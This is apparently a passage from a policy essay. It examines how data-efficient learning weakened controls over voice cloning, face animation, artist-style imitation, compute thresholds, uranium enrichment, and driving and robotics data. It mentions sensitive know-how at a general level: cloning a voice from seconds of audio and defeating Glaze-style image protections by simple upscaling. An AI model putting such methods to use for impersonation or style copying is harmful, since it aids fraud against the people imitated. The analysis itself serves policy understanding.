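### Copying a voice

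A good synthetic copy of a voice used to require the speaker's cooperation. According to *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), developers trained earlier systems on dozens of hours of speech from one person or hundreds of hours from several, and needed clean studio recordings. Some systems could attempt a new voice from a short clip, but the results were much less natural and less like the speaker.

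Microsoft's VALL-E copies an unfamiliar voice from three seconds of audio. It converts the clip into tokens and continues the sequence, much as a language model continues a prompt. The new speech keeps the speaker's voice and emotion, and the echo of the room.

Only the recording of the target speaker became shorter, while the amount of speech from other people grew enormously. Two later systems show this, one from Alibaba (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026) and one from the American company Zyphra (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026).

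| System | Recording of the target speaker | Speech used for general training |
|---|---|---|
| Typical systems before VALL-E | Dozens of hours for one good voice | At most 600 hours |
| VALL-E, 2023 | 3 seconds | 60,000 hours |
| Qwen3-TTS, January 2026 | 3 seconds | Over 5 million hours |
| ZONOS3-Mini, November 2026 | 1 to 60 seconds during pretraining | 6.1 million hours |

The amount of general training data grew about ten-thousandfold, while the amount of audio from the target speaker shrank to seconds. A pretrained voice model works like the fixed amount of added data in Tucker and colleagues' analysis.

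Developers may also need less general data than these totals suggest. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that OmniVoice trained on 581,000 hours, less than a tenth as much as ZONOS3-Mini. In Clark and colleagues' own tests, OmniVoice scored 83.1 out of 100 for similarity to the speaker and ZONOS3-Mini scored 81.2, though OmniVoice had the advantage of receiving a transcript along with the clip.

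People get little protection from voice cloning by limiting how much of their voice is online. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports similarity scores of 3.87 with two seconds of reference audio, 4.02 with six and 4.03 with eight. Developers also can't easily supervise who clones a voice, because anyone can download Qwen3-TTS or ZONOS3-Mini, and ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

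### Copying a face

Animating a person's face also came to require less data. Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models*, write that realistic systems had needed several minutes of video or a large set of photographs, plus hours of processing, for each new person. They first trained their system on videos of many other people, each time giving it eight frames of someone and having it produce another frame of the same person in a different pose. With some further training, it could then animate a new person from a few photographs, or even one. Tucker and colleagues cite this system as a case in which data efficiency itself creates the danger, since deepfakes would be much less disruptive if they needed thousands of hours of video.

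*Real-Time Generation of Streamable Talking Portrait Video with Reference-Guided Deep Compression VAEs* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a faster system. It generates video from a speech recording and one or more pictures at 42 frames per second on a single processor, which is fast enough for live video.

More data still helps in copying a person's mannerisms. *Avatar V* (2026) points out that a single picture cannot convey someone's talking rhythm or habitual expressions, and takes these from a video. A copy made from one photograph may therefore fool a stranger more easily than it would a close friend.

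### From obscurity to likeness laws

Before these systems, most people were hard to imitate because few good recordings of them existed. Lawyers use the term practical obscurity for information that is public but so hard to gather or use that it stays private in practice. The term became prominent in a 1989 US Supreme Court case about criminal records scattered across many offices. Obscurity never protected film stars from voice cloning, because hours of their recordings were on sale, and it no longer protects people who have posted one short video.

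Lawmakers have responded mainly by regulating imitations, because it is too late to control the recordings. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Platforms must also have a process for removing these images within 48 hours of a report, according to the law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*.

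A broader American bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give people a federal intellectual property right in their voice and likeness. It would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously in June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Trendacosta (*Tell Congress*, 2026) objects that the bill would add internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms. Such bills also face opposition in the full Senate, where Senator Ted Cruz on September 30 blocked one by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over deepfakes (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

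Denmark drafted a similar right within its copyright law and planned for it to take effect in July 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says that anyone publishing an imitation would need the person's consent, and that protection would last for 50 years after the person's death. The draft exempts parody and satire, but IP Helpdesk (2026) notes that the exemption would not cover misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests.

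These laws can get a fake removed from a platform or help a victim claim damages. They help much less when a caller imitates a relative's voice and asks for money, because the fake never appears on a platform and the victim may not know whom to sue. Hanging up and calling the relative back on a known number works better and doesn't depend on how much data the caller had.

### Copying an artist's style

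Copyright generally does not protect an artist's style, but imitating one well used to take a skilled person a lot of time. Early image generators let people do it by typing a few words, though this worked mainly for artists with many works in the training data.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues at Google removed that limit in *DreamBooth* (2022). They fine-tuned a general image model on three to five photographs of a particular dog or bag, and it could then draw the same object in new settings. Users soon applied the method to styles. Andy Baio's *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) describes how one user trained a model on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert without asking her. The training took two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Google's *StyleDrop* (2023) could imitate a style from a single picture.

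Meanwhile, artists were trying to get their work out of the large datasets. Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, agreed to honor opt-outs for a later version, and by March 2023 the opt-outs covered about 80 million images. An opt-out can keep a picture out of a company's next dataset, but it doesn't stop a user from saving 20 pictures and fine-tuning a model on them at home. For example, the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski's name had appeared in tens of thousands of prompts. When his name had much less effect in the version of Stable Diffusion released in November 2022, users trained a small add-on that brought his style back.

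Some artists now alter their pictures before posting them to keep image models from imitating their style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that makes changes people barely notice but that make a picture resemble a different style to an image model. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures then learns the wrong style. In the paper's tests, the tool disrupted imitation more than 92 percent of the time.

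Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple steps, such as enlarging the pictures with an ordinary tool before training, could defeat this kind of protection. Artists are at a lasting disadvantage because a copier can keep a protected picture until someone finds a way around the protection. Artists can still bring copyright suits over copied works, and some commercial services refuse requests to imitate living artists by name, but a model on a user's own computer need not have this restriction.

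### Computing thresholds after DeepSeek

Rules on computing power have faced the same problem. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. On most of DeepSeek's tests, V3 did better than the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which took over ten times as much computing power to train. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, whose mathematics scores were close to those of OpenAI's best released reasoning model.

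President Trump revoked the US order on the day R1 came out, for unrelated reasons. Other lawmakers kept computing thresholds but added other criteria. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, though it misses a capable developer that has little revenue.

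DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with the first US export controls, and the United States did not restrict it until October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore doesn't prove that export controls on chips had failed too, although some commentators took it as proof. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

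The United States has since widened the controls. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access to such chips entirely. Efficient training let DeepSeek stay below a fixed threshold, but a shortage of chips can still slow a company trying to keep up with the leaders.

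### Uranium enrichment with less energy

Enriching uranium for a weapon means raising the share of one isotope, uranium-235, from under 1 percent to around 90 percent. The first large-scale method, gaseous diffusion, forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. It uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A modern gas centrifuge, which separates the isotopes by spinning the gas, uses about 50.

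Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 of these units. Doing this over a year takes an average of 1.4 megawatts with diffusion and about 29 kilowatts with centrifuges, which is roughly what two dozen American homes use. Real diffusion plants were also far larger than this minimum, and their size, power lines and waste heat made them hard to hide. A centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building or under a mountain.

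The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them to help build nuclear weapons. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An exile group exposed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed a second, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009.

Governments could no longer rely on spotting a huge plant, so they paid more attention to centrifuge parts and materials. They restricted exports of special steels, carbon fiber and the electronics that control a centrifuge's speed. From 1997, a new type of agreement gave international inspectors wider access to sites and let them take samples from more places. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons program soon afterward.

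Efficient enrichment therefore made nuclear weapons easier to build in secret without making the controls useless. Regulators of training data have fewer other things they can control, because copying a dataset takes no uranium or unusual parts.

### Driving and robotics

Data has remained a bottleneck for much longer in driving. Google began its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. By early 2020 the cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads and the software had driven about 15 billion in simulation, but the company still ran only a small taxi service. A road simulator is less reliable than the rules of Go because its designers have to guess what other drivers will do and which strange situations to include.

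Efficient learning can make this problem worse. Tucker and colleagues point out that a large dataset is more likely to contain unusual cases. A system trained on little data may score well on tests but fail when conditions change, and its developer may be more tempted to release it because of those scores.

A developer also needs data to show that the finished car is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

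−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100 million) = 275 million miles

A better learning method does not shorten this distance, because companies drive these miles to test the system after it has learned. Companies with large fleets therefore keep an advantage over newcomers even if both learn equally well.

Waymo has only recently driven that far. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars now give over half a million rides a week. They still have trouble in unusual situations. In November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure.

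Training data for robots is also scarce. Tucker and colleagues explain that real-world practice is expensive because robots wear out, can break things and need someone to reset the task after each attempt. Google spent 17 months collecting 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots for its 2022 model, RT-1. OpenAI used simulation instead. In 2019 its robot hand could manipulate a Rubik's Cube after the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice, but it completed the hardest scrambles only 20 percent of the time. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed a lack of data.

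Results from November 2026 suggest that this shortage is easing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. General training may be starting to replace some robot data, as it replaced studio recordings for voices. But packing parts is a narrow job, and a 39 percent failure rate would be too high for most workplaces.

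### What separates these cases

A shortage of data stopped protecting people once developers found a good substitute for the missing data. In Go, the substitute was an exact way to check results that took very little computation. For voices, faces and styles, it was a huge amount of data from other people, from which a model could learn almost everything except what was particular to the target. Mistakes also mattered little in these cases, since a user can discard a bad picture or a failed voice clone and try again.

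For many years, driving and robotics had neither an exact way to check results nor a large stock of similar data, and their mistakes can injure people. Data also stayed important in predicting protein structures, even though a wrong prediction on a computer harms nobody, because AlphaFold 2 learned from measurements that only a laboratory could supply.

These cases cannot show how often controls fail, because people remember failed controls better than successful ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 controls fail, and that writers are nine times as likely to describe a failure as a success. Half of the published cases would then be failures. The slower cases here don't correct for this, since they are also well-known examples, chosen for contrast. A fair estimate would have to start from a list of controls made before anyone knew whether they would work. In 2020, Tucker and colleagues knew of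 no systematic record even of how data efficiency had changed over time.
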